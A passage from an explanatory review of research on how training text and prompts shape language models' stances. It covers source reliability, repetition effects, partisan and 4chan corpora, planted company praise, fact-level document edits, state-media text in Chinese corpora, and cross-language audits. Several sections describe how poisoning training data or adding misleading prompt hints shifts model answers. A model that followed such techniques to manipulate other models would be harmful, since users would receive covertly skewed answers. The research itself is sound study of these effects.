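| Employer | 52.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Average | 60.7 | 63.9 | 59.5 |

Birth dates raise these averages considerably. Without them, the newspaper's advantage over social media falls to 56.5 percent and the advantage of correct spelling to 55.7 percent. The paper doesn't explain why dates are so different.

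When Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, Llama still favoured the newspaper version over the novel's in 64.8 percent of cases, so the preference was not simply due to the statements resembling newspaper prose. If the model had only been matching frequencies in similar contexts, it should have favoured the novel's version when prompted in that style.

Other models had the same preference to different degrees. Pythia 6.9B favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3 percent of cases, but correct spelling in only 53.3 percent. Two Chinese models, trained on translated texts, favoured newspapers in 57.2 and 60.1 percent. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. It is unknown whether it continues to grow in today's much larger models.

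These effects are modest compared with the effect of frequency. In Krestnikov's runs with unequal shares, a 60 percent share gave a consistent answer a bigger advantage than newspaper style gave here with Llama. The experiments are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that a small majority could outweigh newspaper style.

### Agreement with the rest of the data

Li and colleagues propose that models learn more from some styles than others because they pick up on features that mark agreement with other training data. Newspaper claims about a person or a place usually match other documents, while novels often contradict them. Learning facts from newspapers therefore helps a model predict other text more than learning facts from novels does.

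To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and opened each newspaper's biographies of invented people with "According to" and the newspaper's name. Some of these people also had biographies with no named source, m that agreed with group A and n that agreed with group B. The rest had only one biography from each group, with conflicting details.

A model that only counted texts about each person would have no preference when each side had one text. The model behaved roughly this way when m and n were equal. But as the ratio shifted towards A, it increasingly favoured A's version, even for people with no other evidence about them. It had carried over A's record from one set of people to another. The same effect appeared with a subtler mark, where all biographies cited the same publication and the groups differed only in whether its volume number was above or below 1,000.

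The same method could undo a preference the model already had. Llama's preference for newspapers over novels almost disappeared when the added texts supported both equally, and it reversed when nine texts supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's.

If the hypothesis is right, a source's authority on a disputed subject depends partly on whether it agrees with the majority on other subjects. Suppose the town's newspaper reports election results and road closures just as other sources do. That record could give it extra weight on fluoride, where the other texts are evenly split. Because this weight comes from agreement rather than accuracy, a careful journal would presumably lose weight in a corpus where most texts repeated the same errors and the journal contradicted them.

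The evidence shows that agreement can create, remove and reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the preference for newspapers arose this way in pretraining, and testing that would take far more compute. Formal text might also just be easier to learn from. In a separate test without conflicts, Llama learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles than from the others. Few researchers have followed this up. In 2026, Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within what a model has learned, including this one.

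### Sources with a track record

Two experiments from 2023 used source labels that had no meaning outside the training data, so a model could learn to treat the sources differently only from their record in that data. *Taken out of context* describes an experiment with 60 invented chatbots and two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two outlets' versions. The researchers then asked a fine-tuned GPT-3 about the other 20.

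| How often TechNews was right in training (%) | How often the model gave TechNews's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

GPT-3 learned which outlet to follow for chatbots it had no independent evidence about. The figures don't show that it overrated TechNews, because a model that gave TechNews's answer a probability of 0.75 would still produce it every time if decoding always picked the most likely answer.

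*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a source's record affects how much a model later learns from it. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B on definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and on separate questions and answers that used the alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which represented sources. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

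In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions or answers. It later answered questions better about aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable string, even though nothing in the second round rewarded treating the two strings differently. The first round had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each string, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters.

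A source's record could even outweigh the evidence on a particular claim. In one variant, the reliable string was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one was wrong 95 percent of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. If pretraining works the same way, a mistake in a dependable newspaper could influence a model more than a correct post on a forum that is usually wrong.

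However, on direct questions about whom an alias stood for, a third string that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, but the reliable string did better when they combined both rounds into one. The firmer conclusion is that the model learned to discount the unreliable source.

The cause of the effect is also unsettled. A training step on a reliable definition may move the weights in a direction that also helps with related questions. The researchers measured such an alignment but could not show that it caused the effect. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes both 2023 results as a form of inference, with a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the training data. Both experiments used small artificial datasets and fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

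### When the conflicting texts are in the prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. They put each fact in a plain table, which removed differences in style, and added an invented source to each. They then measured how much the sources changed the model's answer. For example, if a model gave an answer a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.65 with them, the effect was 15 percentage points.

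On the whole, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this order. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media in three ways:

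- **One account, shown twice.** The same account's table appeared two times. The models' preference moved about 30 points towards social media, enough to reverse it.
- **Two accounts, two tables.** Two accounts gave the same information in separate tables. The shift was about 34 points, and the preference again reversed.
- **Two accounts, one table.** Both names stood above a single table. The shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

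One account supported the claim in the first arrangement, and two did in each of the last two. So the models' answers depended much more on how often the text appeared than on how many sources supported it. Telling the models to disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

Metales and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they asked models whether a claim was true without including a rival claim in the prompt. All the claims in this table were lies about invented people, and the four models were more than a year old at the time.

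| Model | One report: accepted (%) | Three copies (%) | Ten copies (%) | Three different wordings (%) | Three copies, labelled as one source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Llama accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71 percent when they came from three different outlets. Schuster and colleagues, however, found that repeating one account's table shifted every model, including the same small Llama. The tasks may explain the difference, because the models in that study had to choose between two answers.

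Copies add no evidence, but Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did not reject the lies for that reason. It seems to have treated the label as a warning without counting the sources. The label also made it reject true claims about invented people, and it had accepted 64 percent of the lies after seeing one unlabelled report.

Invented facts remove the influence of what a model already knows, but they don't resemble the claims people dispute in public. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models of that period one passage for each side and recorded which passage each model's answer agreed with.

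Relevance to the question mattered most. Passages did much better when the researchers added an opening line saying the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective worked no better than a control edit that added only "Thanks for reading!", and sometimes worked worse.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the preference for newspaper style, because the two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues tested what the model retained after training on thousands of texts. Wan and colleagues told their models to answer only from the passages they were given, so a passage that addressed the question directly had an advantage.

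Models can also detect a difference in reliability without acting on it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models were fairly good at choosing the better of two contradictory sources. But when the prompt contained only untrustworthy text, most models repeated it nearly every time, despite instructions to ignore such sources.

Attributing a wrong answer to an expert can make a model both less accurate and more confident. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to mathematical, legal and medical exam questions saying that a person of a given rank thought the answer was, say, B. They tested 11 models, using four ranks in each field. Without a hint, one version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of the questions on a medical test correctly. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered this by 1.9 points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered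 it by 35.6 points. The physician's wrong hint also made the model more certain, as measured by how concentrated its probabilities were.

One exception to the pattern was Qwen 2.5 14B, which did better on the mathematics questions with a professor's wrong hint than with no hint. Mammen and colleagues read the answers directly from the models' probabilities, so the models did not write out their reasoning. Several models scored close to chance on the mathematics questions even without a hint, and a model that can't work out the answer has little besides the hint to rely on.

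### Vehement wording

None of these experiments isolates the effect of vehemence in training text. The social media style and misspellings that Li and colleagues used often appear in angry writing, but calm writing can have them too. Churina and colleagues used many styles, but they used the same range for both answers. The closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who tested text in the prompt rather than in training and found that more confident text did no better, and sometimes worse.

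Vehement writing could influence models either less or more than calm writing. If vehement texts contradict the rest of the corpus more often than calm ones do, the consistency hypothesis implies that models should learn less from them. But vehement writers also tend to repeat a blunt conclusion, while careful writers state it once and add qualifications. Suppose ten calm articles each say once that fluoride is safe, and ten angry posts each say four times that it is poison. The documents are evenly divided, but 40 of the 50 statements are on the angry side. A model might repeat the angry side's claim more often because it appears more often, even if the anger had no effect.

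The biography experiment could separate the two. Researchers would write a calm and a furious version of each text, matched for length, spelling and number of mentions of the disputed fact. They would then train two models, switching which side had the furious wording. Any preference that switched sides along with the wording would be due to vehemence.

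## What happens when partisan or hostile text is added to the training data?

Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation between training data and stances. To test for a cause, other researchers have changed the training text and compared the resulting models. They have added partisan news and Reddit posts, praise for companies, and abuse from the forum 4chan, and have removed or inserted documents about single facts. Each intervention changed the model, usually in the expected direction. The effects varied widely in size, and partisan text mostly produced small shifts.

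### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two older models, RoBERTa (which fills in missing words) and GPT-2 (which continues text). They built six corpora of about the same size. Three held news articles from outlets that the ratings service AllSides classes as left, centre or right. Two held posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums, and the sixth held posts from non-political forums, as Reddit's "centre". The researchers also used a classifier to remove hateful text, because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

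The researchers then gave each model the Political Compass Test, which scores social views from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian) and economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right). For each statement in the test, RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed with it.

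Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Training on left-leaning Reddit text took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news, while its economic score changed by 0.61 points after Reddit and 0.90 after news. Feng and colleagues suggest that the economic score changed more after news because newspapers report more on the economy, while political arguments on social media are often about culture.

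The average of 1.60 is puzzling because the six-point shift alone should bring the average for three Reddit corpora to at least 2. Shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out, in which case 1.60 understates how far the scores typically moved.

Feng and colleagues also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, which fits the common view that American political writing became more polarised. There were exceptions, such as RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit, which ended up further left on economics with the later text than with the earlier text. The researchers tentatively link this to anti-establishment feeling on the right.

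When the researchers trained RoBERTa for longer and on larger partisan corpora, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never came close to the extremes of −10 or 10.

### What a point on the compass is worth

The Political Compass Test has problems beyond the forced choice that Röttger and colleagues criticised. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out how the test is scored by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Of the 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one affects neither. Switching one answer from one extreme to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47.

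By these weights, the average economic shift after training on news in the 2023 experiment, 0.90, equals less than one complete reversal. The average social shift after training on Reddit equals three or four reversals, and RoBERTa's six-point shift equals about 13 of the 43.

In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, random answers give social scores that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.2. A score of −3.03 would therefore be unlikely if training on left-leaning Reddit had only scrambled RoBERTa's answers. But the training could also have made RoBERTa more likely to disagree with any statement, which could shift its score because a respondent who gives the same answer throughout doesn't necessarily land in the centre. Testing RoBERTa on negated versions of the statements would have checked for this.

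Models' scores on the test also change after training that has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four newer models for four kinds of task, such as summarisation, using a politically rich dataset and a neutral one for each. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 and the political text in 13. Each significantly changed the economic score in 11.

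A change in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed a political view. However, Kamal and colleagues chose their datasets for political content, not for a lean, so they did not test whether one-sided text moves a model towards that side. Feng and colleagues did test this, and opposing corpora generally moved the scores in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as a side effect of extra training.

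### Evidence that doesn't depend on the questionnaire

I find Feng and colleagues' other measurement more convincing than the compass scores. They fine-tuned four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and false news claims. Any consistent difference between the detectors should come from the partisan text, apart from random variation between runs.

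| Partisan training text | Hate against Black people | Hate against white people | Hate against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-trained versions were better at detecting hate against Black people, and the right-trained versions were slightly better at detecting hate against white people. Feng and colleagues say the right-trained versions were also better at detecting hate against men, but this is true only of the version trained on right-leaning news. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men.

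When detecting false claims, versions trained on one side's text tended to be stricter with the other side's media. The choice of text also affected overall performance. RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 88.4 without partisan training to 85.1 after training on right-leaning Reddit text.

Most of these differences are only a point or two, but they appear in a task that doesn't ask for the model's opinion, and after every version received the same fine-tuning. Partisan text can evidently affect what a model treats as hateful or false, as well as its questionnaire answers.

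### Traces of praise for one company

In the 2023 experiment, continued pretraining used only the chosen corpus. In an ordinary training run, a few people's comments make up a tiny share of the text. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many web comments survive filtering, also tested how such small amounts affect a model.

The researchers pretrained models of five sizes from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers, used 40 in training, and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability of an answer that praised the favoured company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50 percent means no preference.

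Models trained without the added text scored between 52.1 and 55.3 percent. The table gives the increase over these scores in percentage points, and the same comparison after supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples that contained none of the added text.

| Parameters | Base model: 0.001% of tokens | Base: 0.01% | Base: 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
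| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the base models, the effect grew much more slowly than the dose. In the largest model, adding a hundred times as much text increased the shift only from 11.2 to 19.0 points. Model size mattered mainly at the lowest dose, where the largest model shifted nearly four times as far as the smallest. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer facts.

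Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its shift (7.4 of 18.6 points), and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The remaining shift in those two was between 0.9 and 3.3 points at every dose, too small to interpret with confidence on a test with only 60 questions across the three pairs.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning erased the preference. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same layout as the added text, but questioned the fine-tuned models in a chat layout. Because next-word prediction depends heavily on context, a model could retain a preference that appears only in text resembling the original. Results from other layouts are consistent with this. When the added text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model's shift was 18.2 points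 before fine-tuning and −0.3 after it. With labels, a shift of 2 or 3 points remained after fine-tuning.

Later training also does not always remove the effects of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which pretraining text about AI systems had effects on models' behaviour that persisted through post-training.

The experiment tested a preference for one car maker rather than a political belief, and it is a better guide to obscure questions than to abortion or taxes. The web probably holds few direct comparisons of Citroen and Renault, so a small amount of praise can make up most of a model's training text on the question. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and the lowest dose was 0.001 percent of that, or roughly half a million tokens. About 6 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 have a political lean. If they are of average length, a model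 trained on the same number of tokens from Dolma 3 would see some three billion tokens of political text. Adding half a million on one side of a major national dispute would change the balance far less than it would for the two car makers.

### Adding 4chan

Developers usually try to remove abusive text before training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing it makes abuse harder to control later. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the filtered web corpus C4 and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, training two models for each mixture.

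The idea comes from a theory of how neural networks store concepts. A network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Suppose the direction for toxic language has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for slang. Moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from slang, and its informal writing suffers. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

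Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the difference. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has read very little abuse should represent it poorly, and suppressing it should do more collateral damage.

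The researchers looked for a clearer representation of toxicity in OLMo-1B using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They trained a probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25 percent 4chan data than with none (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The more useful change was that more heads had highly accurate probes.

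Steering, the main method for reducing toxicity, uses only the best 30 of those heads, shifting their activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared three strengths of steering with a prompt asking for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic scorer rated the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts for toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss in the table is each model's loss on ordinary web text.

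| Method | Toxicity: C4 only | Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

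The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model when neither was treated, but less toxic when both received the same treatment, whichever treatment was used. Weak steering reduced its toxicity to 16.3, lower than strong steering achieved on the clean model, with a much smaller increase in loss. The benefit of adding 4chan data was large with DPO but less than two points with supervised fine-tuning.

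Results on a second set of prompts were similar overall, but the differences varied in size. Weak steering brought the clean model to 24.8 and the 4chan model to 20.1, a much smaller gap than in the table. DPO brought them to 29.7 and 13.0.

One drawback of the approach is that the base model produces more abuse when used without detoxification. On the second set of prompts, the score rose from 31.2 to 46.1. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text. Its loss rose by 0.61, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell, on geometric average, to a little over half its previous value. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10 percent 4chan data and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. The researchers warn that the best share will differ for other models. General knowledge hardly changed, with average accuracy on eight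 standard tests between 51 and 52 percent for every mixture.

4chan posts differ from C4 in many ways besides hostility, such as being short, informal and conversational, and the experiment does not control for these differences. Training a model on an equal amount of friendly forum chat would show how much of the benefit comes from the hostility.

### Does the 4chan result hold up?

Several later papers support part of this finding, though none of those discussed here repeats the training run. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites half a dozen papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models trained on a higher proportion of toxic data can be better at recognising toxicity, and easier to align as a result.

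The finding doesn't extend to every kind of unwanted text. The same paper describes models trained on data that excluded a whole subject, such as medicine. Removing individual tokens made these models easier to control on that subject, while removing whole documents made them harder to control. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats kept unwanted knowledge out of the model even when people later tampered with it. It suggests that precise knowledge differs from toxicity because it comes from a small number of documents. A widely held political position is closer to toxicity, since it appears in so much text that a filter would struggle to keep it from the model.

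*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested removing hostile text instead of adding it, and included the kind of control missing from the 4chan study. In its small training corpus, 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's measured social bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt general performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the content of the removed sentences mattered.

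When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences in milder language while preserving their meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. One explanation is that much of the bias lies in what the sentences claim rather than how rudely they put it. Another, suggested in the paper, is that the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases into the corpus. The distinction between content and tone matters for disputes because a filter that removes insults would do little about the opinions behind them.

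*IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduces the influence of toxic examples during training, the opposite of Li and colleagues' approach, and reports less toxic and more robust models. The two results are compatible because adding toxic examples helps only if someone steers or trains the model afterwards. If people will use the base model as it is, suppressing those examples helps.

Li and colleagues scored their models on toxicity and general ability but not on political stances, so nobody knows whether the models also picked up 4chan's views on immigration, for example. Nor have they tested the more hopeful possibility that training a model on extremists' arguments makes it better at recognising and describing those arguments without adopting them.

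### Removing or inserting documents about one fact

The experiments described so far change a lot of text at once. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made narrower changes in *Rewriting History*. Their method requires models whose developers publish both the training data in its original order and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers find facts that the model learned between two checkpoints, return to the earlier checkpoint, edit the documents that came next, and repeat that stretch of training. They then compare the new model with the original to see what the edits changed.

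The experiments tested OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on simple facts, such as the capital of France. In one condition, every document that mentioned both "Paris" and "France" was replaced, and the same was done for the other facts. This affected between 0.5 and 4.7 percent of the documents. Accuracy on these facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer, so the models still learned many of the facts without any document that mentioned both terms together.

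To stop the learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned *either* name, which was 17 to 44 percent of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in both conditions, so the edits hadn't made the model worse overall.

Researchers also moved documents that mentioned both names to an earlier stretch of training, and the model learned more of the facts early, though never all of them. Learning the rest may depend on documents from before that stretch, or on chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly.

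Exam-style questions gave similar results. For each question in MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, the researchers used a keyword search to find the most relevant documents and replaced up to 1,000 of them. The larger model's accuracy on recently learned questions fell from 84.8 to 46.8 percent, and the smaller model's from 89.8 to 76.0 percent. Always choosing the most common answer would score 26.9 percent.

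The part of the study closest to a stance concerns gender and jobs. In one test sentence, a developer argues with a designer because "she" did not like the design, and the model has to say which of them "she" is. Both the smaller and larger models were more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. Nadkarni and colleagues switched the pronouns that fitted the stereotype in documents mentioning these jobs, so that "he" became "she" for a mostly male job. After retraining, the accuracy gap shrank in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female jobs.

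This edit changes only which association the text supports, not the subject or the amount of text. It therefore isolates cause better than adding a new corpus, which also brings new topics, authors and styles. A similar edit for the fluoride dispute would keep every document but reverse its conclusion.

The retrained stretches were short, between 150 and 500 steps near the start of pretraining, when models learn fastest. Later text might strengthen or undo the effects. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating the same training on the same data gave slightly different results, apparently because of how the computation is spread across many chips. They ran each condition three or five times because a difference of a point or two between single runs can look like an effect of the data.

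### Cause and size

Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. The data can be a cause even if there are other causes or the behaviour persists after the data is removed. By that standard, training text causes some of a model's leanings. Partisan text changed how RoBERTa classified hate speech, praise changed which company a base model favoured, and switching pronouns weakened a stereotype.

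The size of the effect in a real political dispute is much less certain, because the experiments differ in ways that affect it. Feng and colleagues trained their models on the partisan text after all other training, which may have given it extra weight. Graf and colleagues mixed the praise in throughout pretraining, as would happen with real comments. The studies also used different scales, so a six-point shift on the compass can't be converted into percentage points of brand preference.

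The effect of new text probably depends on how much text about the same question a model has already been trained on, including text that bears on it only indirectly. RoBERTa had finished pretraining before it was trained on partisan text, and further training on that text alone usually moved its scores by the equivalent of only a few answers. Questions about Citroen and Renault had little competing text, and a very small amount of new text shifted a base model by 11 points. Some facts also survived the removal of every document naming both halves of the fact, which suggests that related text can support an answer without stating it.

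If so, it would be hard for a single campaign to change a model's stance on abortion and much easier to change its answer about one town's water supply, at least before post-training. A direct test would train a model on the same amount of extra text about a heavily discussed claim and an obscure one, but these experiments don't include that comparison.

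## Do models answer differently in languages whose speakers disagree?

Retraining a model on altered text is expensive, but researchers can instead ask one model the same question in several languages and compare its answers. For example, a large model has been trained on Russian, Ukrainian, English and Chinese accounts of the war in Ukraine, and the prevailing accounts differ between languages. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because the thing under study varies without a researcher changing it.

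A difference seems likely because next-word prediction depends on context, and language is part of the context. If Russian texts about the invention of radio name Alexander Popov more often than English ones do, a model should also name him more often in Russian than in English. But models carry much of what they learn from one language to another, which should make their answers more similar.

### Scripted news in the training data

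Government control of the press is one possible cause of such differences. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined it in *State media control influences large language models* through six studies, five of them about China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

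More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text. There were about 41 matching documents for every page from Chinese Wikipedia, but that page count leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia passages in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

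The second study tested commercial models for traces of the same articles. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data probably included the articles or copies of them.

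Neither study shows that this text changes a model's answers. To test whether it does, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news matched for topic and date, and a third on general Chinese web pages without the state-coordinated ones. They trained every copy on up to 64,000 documents, then gave each the same fine-tuning in English. They used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama that had only the fine-tuning.

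All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The original Llama answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

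The researchers chose the text and kept the rest of training the same, so the differences between the three copies come from the text they were trained on. However, the articles came last in pretraining, which gives them extra weight, as in the experiments with partisan English text. They also had little other Chinese text to compete with, so a commercial model trained on far more Chinese would presumably shift less. General web pages also made the answers more favourable, so scripted news can't account for the whole effect of training on Chinese text. Censorship may have shaped those pages too, by removing criticism, but the experiment had no uncensored Chinese internet to compare them with.

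### From China to 37 countries

The other three studies are audits, which test finished models from the outside. In the first, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into one language to hide the language of the prompt. Nine research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance.

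With a language model as the judge, the figure was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Both were higher than the figures for the smaller models from the same companies. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last audit covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the official language, and compared the answers with the country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders. The less free the press, the more often the official-language answer was more favourable than the English one. Where the press was freest, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the official language were slightly more critical.

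These audits are correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people publish online. Comparing answers with those in English adds another problem, because English-language journalists may write more harshly about Turkmenistan than about Norway, which alone would make the Turkmen answers look favourable. Waight and colleagues partly addressed this by using Spanish and then Chinese as the comparison language. The pattern held with both, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

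The models in the published audits are now old. The same researchers report in a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that they repeated the analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found the same relationship.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

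The balance was negative in every language, ranging from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. In Russian it was −45. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71 across 41 donors).

Chupilkin points to the Central African Republic's military ties with Russia. A more mundane explanation is that models have little Sango text to learn from. A model that processes the statements poorly would rate the two sets more alike, which would also move the balance towards zero. This explanation is weaker for the donor countries, most of which have widely written languages.

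### Who invented the aeroplane?

Many Brazilians credit the aeroplane to Alberto Santos-Dumont rather than the Wright brothers. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 such disputes in twelve languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented X?") and others named two rivals. The researchers sent every prompt to each model five times, collected 75,896 usable answers, and had another language model record whom each answer named.

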